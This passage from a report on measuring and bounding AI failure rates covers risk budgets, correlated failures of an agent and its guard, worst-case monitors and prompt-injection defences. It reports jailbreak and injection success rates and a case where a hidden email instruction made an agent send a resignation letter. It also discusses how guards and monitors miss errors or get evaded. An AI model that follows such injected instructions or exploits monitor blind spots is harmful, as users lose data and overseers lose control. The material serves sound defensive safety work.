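Schwarzer and Niekum change the model itself so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

Training could also reduce this error by making the model more dangerous, for example by raising the scores on test prompts until the line is high enough. In one trial, the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore let a score influence the training only when the change would lower that score. A lighter version penalises any increase above the original score and changes the model as little as possible.

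| Setting | Reduction in squared forecast error |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that must not reveal a password | about 60-fold |
| Game in which an agent must avoid traps | 14-fold |
| Toxic messages from real users (lighter version) | 3.2-fold |

These are squared errors, so the errors themselves shrank by factors of roughly eight, four and two. On the password task, ordinary safety training reduced the squared error less than sixfold, although it lowered the highest leak probability about as much. In the game, simply training the agent to do better improved the forecast 15-fold, so the special method had no advantage there unless Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected the forecasts.

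The training requires examples of the rare prompts. In the password task, 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that the researchers had optimised against the model, and new attacks of the same type made up the same share of the final test. The method can therefore make a known kind of rare failure easier to forecast, but there is no evidence that it helps with kinds left out of the training.

The experiments by Schwarzer and Niekum were also small. They trained no model with more than 8 billion parameters, and their language-model scores covered only the first word or so of a reply. A model could keep such a score low and still leak the password later. They checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from one trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training. In their first attempts on toxic messages, both their main method and ordinary safety training ruined the models' replies.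 The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour had applied to the first token the model generated rather than the first token of its reply. The runs with the lighter version applied it to the reply, and those models still answered normally.

### Proved bounds for a single prompt

Importance sampling and forecasting both estimate the probability of a violation. For a short answer to a single prompt, we can also prove limits on that probability. The exact probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a program with enough time could list every answer, check each one and add up the probabilities of the violations.

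*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) showed that a partial list of a model's possible answers is enough to prove bounds on the probability of a violation. The program always extends the most likely unfinished answer and runs a checker on each answer it completes. At any point, the program has tallied the total probability of answers that obey the policy, answers that violate it, and answers not yet resolved. If these shares are 80%, 5% and 15%, the probability of a violation must be between 5% and 20%. This range doesn't depend on luck in sampling, and more computing narrows it.

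The program was tested on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the task, a violation meant leaking an email address, writing insecure code or producing toxic text. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of a violation was above 10%, and safe otherwise. On the toxicity task, the program proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a similar method based on random sampling. With Qwen3-4B, for example, it proved 54 of 300 prompts risky and 142 safe, and left 104 undecided.

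"Safe" here still allows one violation in ten answers. To prove a rate below one in a million, the program would have to resolve at least 99.9999% of the probability. For Qwen3-4B on the toxicity task, an average of 22% remained unresolved. To save memory, the program ignores the least likely tokens, which can leave up to 1% of the probability unresolved at each step. The answers had at most 16 or 32 tokens, about a sentence, and the number of possible answers grows very quickly with length. The proof also assumes the checker is correct, so on the toxicity task it bounds how often a classifier would label the text toxic.

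In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove only a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. Their program searches first where harmful answers seem most likely and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The true probability can't be lower than this total, so the method can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

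For one harmful request to a model with 3 billion parameters, they proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least four in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of generated text found no harmful answers and gave a 95% upper confidence limit of about 5%. The true probability could be anywhere between these figures, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Their checker flagged any answer containing a word from a short list, so it could also flag harmless answers.

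### From one prompt to a deployment

Even a strong proof about one prompt doesn't cover other prompts. Suppose a company draws 1,000 prompts at random from its traffic and proves that each has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a violation. Suppose also that one prompt in 10,000 across all traffic has a 20% chance of causing one, and the rest are as safe as those the company tested. The sample has about a 90% chance of containing none of the risky prompts. But a million prompts in use would include about 100 of them, which would cause about 20 violations. All the other prompts together would cause fewer than one on average.

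The 1,000 proofs show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of prompts have a violation probability above the one-in-a-million limit. Since those prompts might produce a violation every time, the overall violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The company could have reached the same bound with much less work by sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts and finding no violations. The number of prompts limits what the company can guarantee, however precisely it knows each prompt's violation probability.

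Proofs for single prompts are more useful for showing that a model is unsafe. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from combinations of ordinary requests and instructions meant to break a model's safeguards. They concluded with 95% confidence that, for every model, at least 42% of such prompts in the email task were risky. This statistical guarantee applies to that set of combinations and does not cover other kinds of attack.

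To get a lower bound on the overall rate from the probabilities of single prompts, the company has to assume something about how those probabilities vary between prompts, as Jones and colleagues do with their straight line. Angell and colleagues took a more direct approach, using their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict how bad the worst of the remaining 70% would be. The predictions were accurate, but the two groups were alike because they came from a random split of a single pool of rewordings, whereas an attacker who writes a new kind of request is working outside that pool.

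## Dividing an acceptable risk among components

Aircraft and nuclear engineers had to show that failures were extremely rare long before anyone asked this of AI, and they couldn't do it by testing whole systems either. They usually start by setting an acceptable rate for a certain kind of accident. They then divide this *risk budget* among the parts of the system that could cause the accident, so that each part has its own target, which its builders can design for and try to check.

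Civil aviation divides risk this way. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes a goal of less than one accident per 10 million flying hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion hours, or 10^-9 per hour. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) derives the same number from the rule that makers must not expect any catastrophic failure in the lifetime of a fleet. A fleet, meaning all aircraft of one type, may make up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each.

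No calculation can settle what frequency is tolerable. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and Bloomfield and Rushby quote a former head of Volkswagen who thought that even 320 deaths from driverless cars would be a disaster.

A risk budget can be safely split among separate causes of failure even if the causes are connected, because the probability that at least one failure happens is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities. For example, 100 failure conditions at 10^-9 each can't exceed 10^-7 in total. The calculation is riskier when several safeguards protect against the same cause, because engineers then multiply the safeguards' failure probabilities, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

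### A budget for an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's customer database, and the company can tolerate one permanent loss of data per century. The agent performs 100,000 operations a year, such as clearing out old records, in which a mistake would permanently destroy data. The risk budget is therefore 0.01 losses a year divided by 100,000 operations a year, or 10^-7 losses per operation.

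The model makes a destructive mistake on one occasion in 10,000 (10^-4), which would mean ten losses a year. So the company adds a *guard*, a monitor that can block each command. On one occasion in 1,000 (10^-3), the guard would fail to stop such a mistake. If the errors of the model and the guard are independent, both go wrong on

10^-4 × 10^-3 = 10^-7

of occasions, which just meets the budget.

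The company still has to show that the two rates are correct. If a component fails with a small probability ε on each trial, its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is about e^(−nε). To be 95% confident that the rate is below ε, the company needs enough trials that a component with rate ε would pass them all only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−nε) = 0.05 gives nε = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the company needs about 3/ε trials without a failure. The earlier 3/n bound for clean test runs comes from this same *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the company needs about 4.6/ε trials without a failure.

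The company would need 30 million occasions without a loss, or 300 years of the agent's work, to support 10^-7 directly. Testing the parts separately takes 30,000 trials for the model and 3,000 for the guard. The budget cuts the testing about 900-fold, but the whole reduction comes from assuming that the two parts fail independently.

If one trial fails, the test can still support the same claim with about 4.7/ε trials in total, as long as nobody changes the component. But developers normally fix the fault they find, and the trial count for the repaired component starts again at zero.

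### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts targets like these into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Some safety functions act only when something calls on them, as an emergency shutdown does, and their limit is a probability of failure per demand. Others work all the time, and their limit is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the standard's guidance on how much failure-free history supports each level. At 95% confidence, it is:

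| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 300 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 3,000 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 30,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 300,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 3 billion |

These histories come from applying the rule of three to the strict end of each band. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies it to the lenient end, so its tables require a tenth as many demands. A supplier who says a product's history supports SIL 3 could mean 30,000 demands without a failure, or only 3,000.

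Ladkin and Littlewood stress that the mathematics requires the mix of inputs in future use to be identical to the mix in the recorded history, and the records to contain every failure. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally does in the new one, the software will fail there despite its clean history.

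Daniels and Tudor doubt that such conditions ever hold well enough. Their example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for about 35,000 hours without failing, then failed on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each, a total of a million hours, would probably not have revealed the fault. Standards also differ on whether software can have a failure rate at all.

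They also point out that a new version of the software needs a new operating history. This is a serious problem for AI agents because companies replace their models often. If the database company changes its model every three months, each version handles only about 25,000 occasions. Even if a version makes no mistakes, its record supports an error rate of only about 1.2 × 10^-4, so operating experience alone would never confirm the 10^-4 in the budget.

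### Why testing can't confirm one failure in a billion

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test flight software that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such software fails on average once in 10^10 hours, so a tester running one unit would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 units running side by side, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

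Testing takes too long in that case because testers can't run flight software much faster than it runs in the air. Butler and Finelli concede that testers can measure very low failure rates in a slow system if they can speed it up enough. An AI agent may be closer to such a system. A large developer could run thousands of copies of the database agent to simulate 30 million occasions. It would then have to show that the simulated occasions resemble real ones and find a way to recognise every loss among the results.

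*Reliability-growth models* seem to offer a shortcut. Each time a program fails, programmers fix the bug, and the model uses the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. For one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On their fitted curve, each fix cuts the rate by about three quarters.

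A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second must fail on fewer than about three inputs in 10^15 to meet the target. The curve reaches that level after 23 fixes. But programmers can fix a bug only after it has caused a failure, and the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to cause one. For the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates are right only if a curve fitted to common bugs still holds for bugs tens of billions of times rarer.

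Aircraft nevertheless get certified, because engineers know more about them than test results show. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if we know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another n. But engineers who have examined the design closely may already be 95% confident that it contains no faults. In that case, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. A new type of aircraft might need about 100,000 safe hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough, and each year of safe flying would then support confidence in the next. Philip Koopman objects that early passengers bear more of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but consider the risk tolerable from the start.

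The same reasoning can work for a simple guard but not for the agent's model, because nobody understands a large neural network well enough to be 95% confident that it has no faults.

### When the model and the guard fail together

Engineers speak of *common-cause failure* when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. If someone has given the live customer database a name that looks like a test copy, the name could mislead the model into deleting it and the guard into allowing the deletion. What matters for the budget is how many of the model's own mistakes the guard misses:

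| Share of the model's mistakes that the guard misses | Losses per occasion | Losses over time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 10^-7 | One a century |
| 1% | 10^-6 | One a decade |
| 10% | 10^-5 | One a year |
| 100% | 10^-4 | Ten a year |

In the worst case, the guard misses every mistake the model makes, so adding it does not reduce the risk, even though the guard's overall error rate could still be 10^-3.

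The best-known evidence on common causes comes from software that several people write separately in the hope that their mistakes will differ. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program without discussing it, then ran the programs on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, but on some inputs eight failed together. The average failure rate was 0.07%, so if the failures had been independent, the chance of this happening even once in a million inputs would have been less than one in a trillion.

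The students made similar mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were very similar.

Programs written by AI also tend to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. At least two of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many agents made the same geometry error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they tested the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them.

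Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures per million fell from 387 to 131, about a threefold improvement. An engineer who assumed that the programs failed independently, at the same individual rates, would have expected it to fall to about 0.3, an improvement of more than a thousandfold.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the same effect in guards for AI agents. Language models and a set of 174 text-matching rules judged 560 actions that a guard should block, such as deleting a production database. Two of the language models each missed 10.5% of these actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules alone missed more than either model, 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one of the models, close to the 1.4% expected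 from independent errors.

This suggests that a guard should work differently from the model it checks. A guard's accuracy alone is a poor guide to its value in a group. When Yang added rules about cloud services, the rule set's own misses fell by a fifth, but the new rules stopped no additional actions when three language models were also checking, because the models already caught the same ones. A guard's miss rate also depends on whether passing a case to a person counts as a catch. One language model missed 1.4% of the actions if it does and 9.8% if it doesn't. A budget that uses the lower figure has to include the person's error rate.

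Yang detected no link between the rules' errors and the models' errors but could not establish that they were independent. The test may also have been easier than real use, because nobody was trying to get past the guards. The rules missed 52.9% of one set of actions, which mostly involved cloud services and other matters that the original rules did not target.

Testing is unlikely to settle the question at the low failure rates a budget requires. Suppose the database company tests the model and guard together on 30,000 occasions. The model will make about three destructive mistakes. If the guard misses one in ten of these, the test still has a 74% chance of showing no loss, even though the true rate of loss is 100 times the budget. Butler and Finelli give an example in which testers could run a system for 100 years, see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that its parts fail independently.

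The company could provoke mistakes and count how many the guard stops. If the guard stopped all of about 3,000 provoked mistakes, that would support a miss rate below 0.1%. But provoked mistakes may be easier to detect than those the model makes in ordinary work. Collecting 3,000 ordinary mistakes would take 30 million occasions, as many as testing the whole system would.

### A bound that holds under any correlation

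If the correlations between failures are unknown, a monitor can calculate the risk for the worst case. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that computes the highest probability of a violation that any correlation could produce, given the available information.

In one of their examples, an agent wants to send an outside service a request that draws on two earlier messages. The policy forbids this if either message concerns a confidential matter. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 for one message and 0.25 for the other. A monitor that blocks only when a single message reaches 0.50 would let the request through. But the probability that at least one message is confidential could be as high as 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, if the two are never confidential together. It would be about 0.59 if they were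 independent, and 0.45 if they overlapped as much as possible. The worst-case monitor uses 0.70 and blocks the request, which might be a false alarm.

When a violation requires several things to go wrong at once, its probability in the worst case equals that of the least likely one. For example, an agent might run the same redaction tool twice on a file to remove private data. If the tool fails with probability p, the probability that both runs fail may also be p, because a tool that overlooks a name once will probably overlook it again. Assuming the runs are independent would give only p².

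Both rules apply when an agent redacts file A, joins it to file B and sends the result to a supplier. Suppose A contains private data with probability 0.9, the redaction fails with probability 0.1, and B contains private data with probability 0.2. The worst-case probability of a leak is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30, while assuming independence gives 0.272. If the company blocks anything at or above 30%, it would send the joined file if it assumed independence, but block it if it used the worst case.

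In longer runs, the same fact can matter at several steps, so adding up the worst case at each step would overstate the risk. An exact answer requires searching every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem that tracks facts only in pairs. They prove its answer is never lower than the true worst case, though it can be higher.

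They tested the method on two sets of recorded agent runs, with randomly generated probabilities. With a limit of 20%, it flagged every run whose worst-case risk was over the limit, in about a quarter of a second on average. A simulation that assumed independence flagged 60% of those runs in one set and 88% in the other. These results support the calculation, but they don't show how many real leaks the method would prevent, because the standard of success was the worst case. The bound can also approach 100% on long runs that combine many files, and the monitor would then block nearly everything.

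The method also assumes that attackers can't change how often the tools fail. Solko-Breslin and colleagues argue that this is reasonable if the tools receive only trusted inputs or withstand manipulation, but they leave it to others to determine when that is true. An attacker who can write text that the redaction tool overlooks could raise its failure rate from 10% to nearly 100% for the files that matter. The bound allows for any correlation between failures, but it would still be calculated from the incorrect 10% rate.

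### A complex component behind a simple guard

The worst-case rule gives the database agent a bound of 10^-4, the smaller of its two error rates. Unless we assume independence, one of the two components has to meet a budget of 10^-7 by itself. The model is too complex for that, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and putting the effort into a guard that engineers can build and verify by conventional methods.

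Their example is a drone that an AI flies inside a fixed block of airspace. A navigation system tracks the drone's position, and a guidance system takes over if it is about to leave the block. Neither system uses machine learning, so engineers can analyse both thoroughly. The AI may fly badly inside the block, but the safety claim concerns only whether the drone stays there.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard "possibly perfect" if engineers have strong reasons to believe that it contains no faults. This changes the arithmetic, because whether the guard has a fault is a fixed fact about its design. If the database agent's guard has no faults, it stops every destructive mistake. If it has one, losses could be as common as the model's mistakes, at 10^-4. A company that is 99.9% confident in the guard can therefore expect a loss rate of at most

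0.001 × 10^-4 = 10^-7,

however the errors of the model and the guard coincide.

This 10^-7 means something different from the one in the original budget. With independent errors, the company would lose data about once a century. With the guard, it has a 99.9% chance of never losing data and a 0.1% chance that the guard is faulty, which could mean up to ten losses a year. The 99.9% is also a judgement about the proof and its assumptions, including that every command goes through the guard, and counting failures cannot confirm it directly.

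The design works only if the guard can recognise danger without relying on AI, which is hard for a self-driving car. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software's output would have shared the error. A simpler guard could brake for any object close ahead, but it would brake abruptly, sometimes for no reason, and wouldn't prevent collisions from the side.

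Nuclear plants make a crude guard more tolerable by adding a system that acts before it. A control system runs the reactor, a limitation system steps in when conditions drift towards danger, and a verified shutdown system acts if both fail. The safety claim depends only on the shutdown system, so the limitation system, which reduces the number of expensive shutdowns, doesn't need the same level of proof. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for cars, in which a second AI system avoids most dangerous situations before the emergency brake has to act.

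Sometimes it is easier to change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a driverless shuttle bus, which needs no sophisticated perception if it runs on its own closed track. Before any deletion, the database company could have a short program copy the affected records to storage that the agent can't reach. The program doesn't have to detect mistaken deletions, so a misleading database name can't affect it. Engineers would have to prove that no deletion can start before the copy is complete, and that the agent has no other way to reach the database or the copies.

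## When a low failure rate is enough

A company can be right to use an AI system that it can't prove safe, and right to do without a sound filter that it could have added. The choice depends mainly on what a violation costs and how much useful work the filter would block. Let ε be the probability that an output is a violation, L the average loss from a violation, V the value of a useful output, and b the extra share of useful outputs that the filter would block. Without the filter, the company loses εL per output on average. With it, the company loses about bV. The filter is therefore worth having when

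εL > bV.

Suppose ε is 10^-4, b is 5% and V is $0.10, so the filter costs half a cent per output. If a violation costs $10, the company loses an average of a tenth of a cent per output without the filter, and the low failure rate is enough. If a violation costs $1,000, it loses an average of ten cents per output, 20 times the cost of the filter. The company breaks even on the filter when a violation costs bV/ε, or $50.

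The answer can change a lot with b. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites a result in which CaMeL, the system that labels data by origin, solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. If each task is worth $5, losing seven tasks in 100 costs $0.35 per task, and at ε = 10^-4 the break-even loss is $3,500. But in the rerun on banking tasks described earlier, CaMeL's policy checks reduced the number of tasks solved by 29 in 100, which would raise the break-even loss to $14,500.

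Companies usually know ε least well. After 1,000 tests without a failure, ε could still be as high as 0.3%, which in the first example would lower the break-even loss to $1.67. L is also easy to underestimate, because it should include losses to other people. If an agent leaks a customer's medical file, the customer may lose far more than the company does.

### Where the average misleads

An attacker who can retry changes ε, which the comparison treats as a fixed property of the system. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

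Real attempts aren't fully independent. The security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes figures for attacks on several models in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for an older model working through a graphical interface. The last column shows what independent attempts would have given:

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
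|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 attempts) | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% (15 attempts) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | almost 100% |

The risk grew several-fold in each case, but more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some attacks fail every time and others succeed quickly. Safeguards reduced the 78.6% only to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 succeeded, so a company can sometimes lower the risk more by narrowing the agent's job than by adding detectors.

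Persistent attackers seem to keep finding attacks that work. In the public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the number of successful attacks on every model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of slowing. A low failure rate against one set of attackers also may not hold against more capable ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable automated attackers could defeat models that had looked robust on public benchmarks.

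A low success rate can deter attackers if each success costs more than it is worth to them. If a malicious email costs $0.05 to send and works with probability 0.2%, an attacker spends about $25 per success on average. That might discourage someone who wants to make a chatbot swear, but not someone who hopes to steal €9,000.

Averages are also a poor guide when a loss is too large to recover from. Suppose a company's system produces 10 million outputs a year, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, while the filter from the first example would cost $50,000 a year, so on average the company saves money without the filter. But it has about a 10% chance of suffering the loss within ten years. If that would bankrupt the company, paying for the filter may be sensible, just as people pay more for home insurance than their expected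 loss. If the loss is somebody's life, later savings can't make up for it.

An insurer could take on the financial risk if its customers' losses came at different times. But customers who use the same model may all lose money at the same time. If a single flaw costs 10,000 of them $1,000 each on the same day, the insurer has to pay $10 million at once, however low the average loss is over the long run.

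Shared models also help attackers practise. Anyone can subscribe to a popular model, try 300 wordings on their own copy and send the victim only the one that worked. The victim sees one attempt, so a limit on attempts per sender would not stop the attack.

### Safety margins and failing grades

*The Economist* and Simon Willison, who had proposed separating planning from reading, disagreed in September 2025 about how much error a secure system can tolerate. Both were discussing the "lethal trifecta", in which an attacker can steal data through an AI agent because the agent reads untrusted material, has access to secrets, and can communicate with the outside world.

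In *Why AI coders need to start thinking like mechanical engineers*, *The Economist* argued that AI engineers should learn from the builders of Victorian bridges, who made them stronger than necessary because they couldn't rely on the quality of their iron. Language models are unpredictable too, so engineers should plan for some errors and leave a safety margin. They could use a more powerful model than the task requires, limit the number of queries from outside sources according to the possible damage, and avoid giving an agent more access than it needs.

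Willison, in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, mostly agreed that software built on language models needs tolerances and redundancy, but he made an exception for security. He wrote that "99% is a failing grade" there because an attacker will find the 1% of attacks that work. He argued that the only reliable protection against this kind of data theft is to remove one of the three ingredients, usually the agent's ability to send data out.

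Willison attacks the bridge analogy at its weakest point. A bridge that can carry twice the expected load is safe partly because lorries don't get heavier in response to the margin, whereas attackers adapt to a defence. Adding a second detector doesn't solve this, because an attacker can keep trying until a message gets past both. Still, some of the magazine's advice doesn't depend on error rates. A cap on outside queries is a hard limit, and an agent without access to a password can't leak it, however clever the attack.

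Willison's rule is also too broad if it means that security can never be probabilistic. A thief with a stolen bank card has a 0.03% chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN if the bank blocks the card after three wrong guesses. The PIN works because skill doesn't help a thief guess a random number and the bank limits the guesses. A detector that catches 99% of prompt injections has neither advantage, because a skilled attacker can succeed more than 1% of the time and can practise elsewhere first.

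Whether a low failure rate is enough also depends on what an attacker can gain. In *Why AI systems might never be secure*, Willison quotes an earlier *Economist* article about the delivery company DPD, which switched off its customer-service chatbot in January 2024 after customers got it to swear. The article called this "annoying rather than costly". A chatbot with no secrets and no power to act can fail often without doing much harm. But removing one part of the trifecta can make an agent much less useful, as with an email agent that can't send email. It also doesn't prevent every kind of harm, since an agent that can't send data out might still delete files.

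Aljumaily and colleagues provide some evidence for both sides. They tested two small open models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 13 tasks, using 156 attack episodes per model for each defence. One defence was a monitor that permits only the actions a user's request authorises. The smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of episodes and the larger model in 84%, but the monitor let the action through in only 1.3% and 7.7% of episodes. Another defence, a statistical one, marked untrusted text and used a language model to detect attacks. With this defence, the smaller model obeyed the attacker in 12% of episodes and the larger model in none, so it did better than the monitor on the larger model.

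However, these attacks were fixed in advance. Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated attackers who adapt and try again, and the detector always failed eventually. This result is less informative about detectors than it seems, because the simulation assumed that they get weaker with each attempt, and the test of the larger real model contradicted that assumption. Against the adaptive attackers, the monitor sometimes let through a false statement in a permitted report or a malicious link in a permitted email, but never a severe action such as changing a machine's settings. The monitors also depended on good programming. Of 33 working variants of the attacks, a carelessly written monitor would let through 18, a more careful one would let through six, and the monitor that checks actions against the user's request would let through only one.

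### What OpenAI and the UK's cyber agency advise

OpenAI takes a position similar to *The Economist*'s for its browser agent, which can read web pages and act on them for a user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) states that the nature of prompt injection "makes deterministic security guarantees challenging" and that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". OpenAI therefore trained a language model to find new attacks, then trained the agent to resist them. The attacking model could test and revise each attack in a simulator before using it.

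One attack it found was an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI hopes to find such attacks before criminals do and to keep making them harder to carry out. It also advises users to give narrow instructions and to stay logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account.

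OpenAI's statement is about an agent that can go almost anywhere on the web, which makes it hard to list its permitted actions in advance. Even there, a program can cap what the agent spends.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre puts more weight on such limits. Its December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the user's text to the database separately. But a language model processes instructions and data alike as text to continue, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

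David C recommends designing the system on the assumption that an attacker can control the model. Ordinary software should restrict what the model can do, and a model that reads a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. The company should also log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed. If the remaining risk is too high, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". In the cost comparison, OpenAI's training mainly lowers ε, whereas David C's restrictions mainly lower L. Lowering L is safer when nobody can measure ε against the attackers the system will face.

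### Four cases

The right mix of measured rates and hard limits depends on the size of the loss, on whether anyone will attack the system, and on whether a program can check the rule:

| Output | Possible loss | Likely to attract attackers? | Can a program check the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in a fixed format | Usually the cost of a retry | No | Yes |
| Payments | Thousands of euros or more | Yes | Only parts of it |
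| Facts from medical notes | From almost nothing to a death | Rarely | Only parts of it |
| Dangerous technical advice | Up to many deaths | Yes | Not in general |

Suppose a model turns delivery notes into records that another program reads, and 1% of the records have a missing bracket or an impossible date. If the other program detects the error and asks again at a cost of one cent, malformed records cost an average of a hundredth of a cent per output, so a low failure rate is clearly enough. But a company may as well use an exact filter, because it is easy to build, it blocks no valid records (so b is zero), and the only expense is running the check.

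The payment agent needs hard limits on amounts and recipients because thieves want the money it handles. Suppose automating an invoice saves €2, and a rule allowing payments only to approved accounts sends 5% of legitimate invoices to a clerk. The rule then costs €0.10 per invoice in lost savings. If one invoice in 10,000 is forged, 3% of forgeries succeed and each success costs €9,000, the rule prevents an expected loss of only €0.027 per invoice, so it doesn't seem worth having. But if thieves hear that the agent is easy to fool and forge one invoice in 1,000, the expected loss rises to €0.27. The company would have to predict how thieves will behave to justify leaving out the rule.

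It could also have a person approve unusual payments, as OpenAI's agent has users confirm purchases. But people who approve requests also make mistakes. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, the reviewer caught 90% of bad requests and never got tired, yet without a monitor, a compromised model that kept submitting requests still got a severe action approved in 92.6% of episodes. Automatically refusing further requests after a fixed number limits this risk. With hard limits on recipients, amounts and daily totals as well, a measured error rate can be enough for the remaining mistakes, such as paying the same small bill twice.

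A hospital might use a model to extract patients' medicines, doses and allergies from doctors' notes. If researchers want to know roughly how many patients take a certain drug, an error rate of 1% may be fine, especially if they check a sample and correct the total. But if a doctor prescribes from the extracted list, one missed penicillin allergy could kill someone.

Simple checks can help with parts of the task. A program could require every extracted dose to appear word for word in the note, which would block invented numbers but also reject a correct dose that the doctor wrote in words. The check can't confirm that a dose belongs to the right medicine. It also can't catch a missed allergy, because an omission leaves nothing in the output to check.

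A statistical guarantee with abstention suits this case better, since most notes don't come from attackers and people can label examples. The hospital should calibrate the system separately for allergies and doses. It also needs to compare the system with the people who would otherwise do the work. If clerks miss 2% of allergies and the system misses 0.5%, sending more notes to clerks could harm patients. For prescribing, it may be safest to use the model as a second reader that can add a warning but never remove one a person has recorded.

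*Dangerous technical advice.* Average failure rates are especially misleading for requests for help with a biological weapon, because the loss could be enormous and irreversible, attackers can try again, and a wording that works on one copy of a model works on the others. This case needs a hard guarantee the most, but nobody has written a rule for it that a program can apply exactly, since the same paragraph about growing bacteria might help a student pass an exam or help someone make a weapon.

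People who have read the same output can disagree about whether it is a violation. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's claim to have broken the safeguards of its model Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from the model, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources and offered no meaningful help in causing harm. Whether a text offers meaningful help is a judgement about what a reader could do with it, which depends on what the reader already knows.

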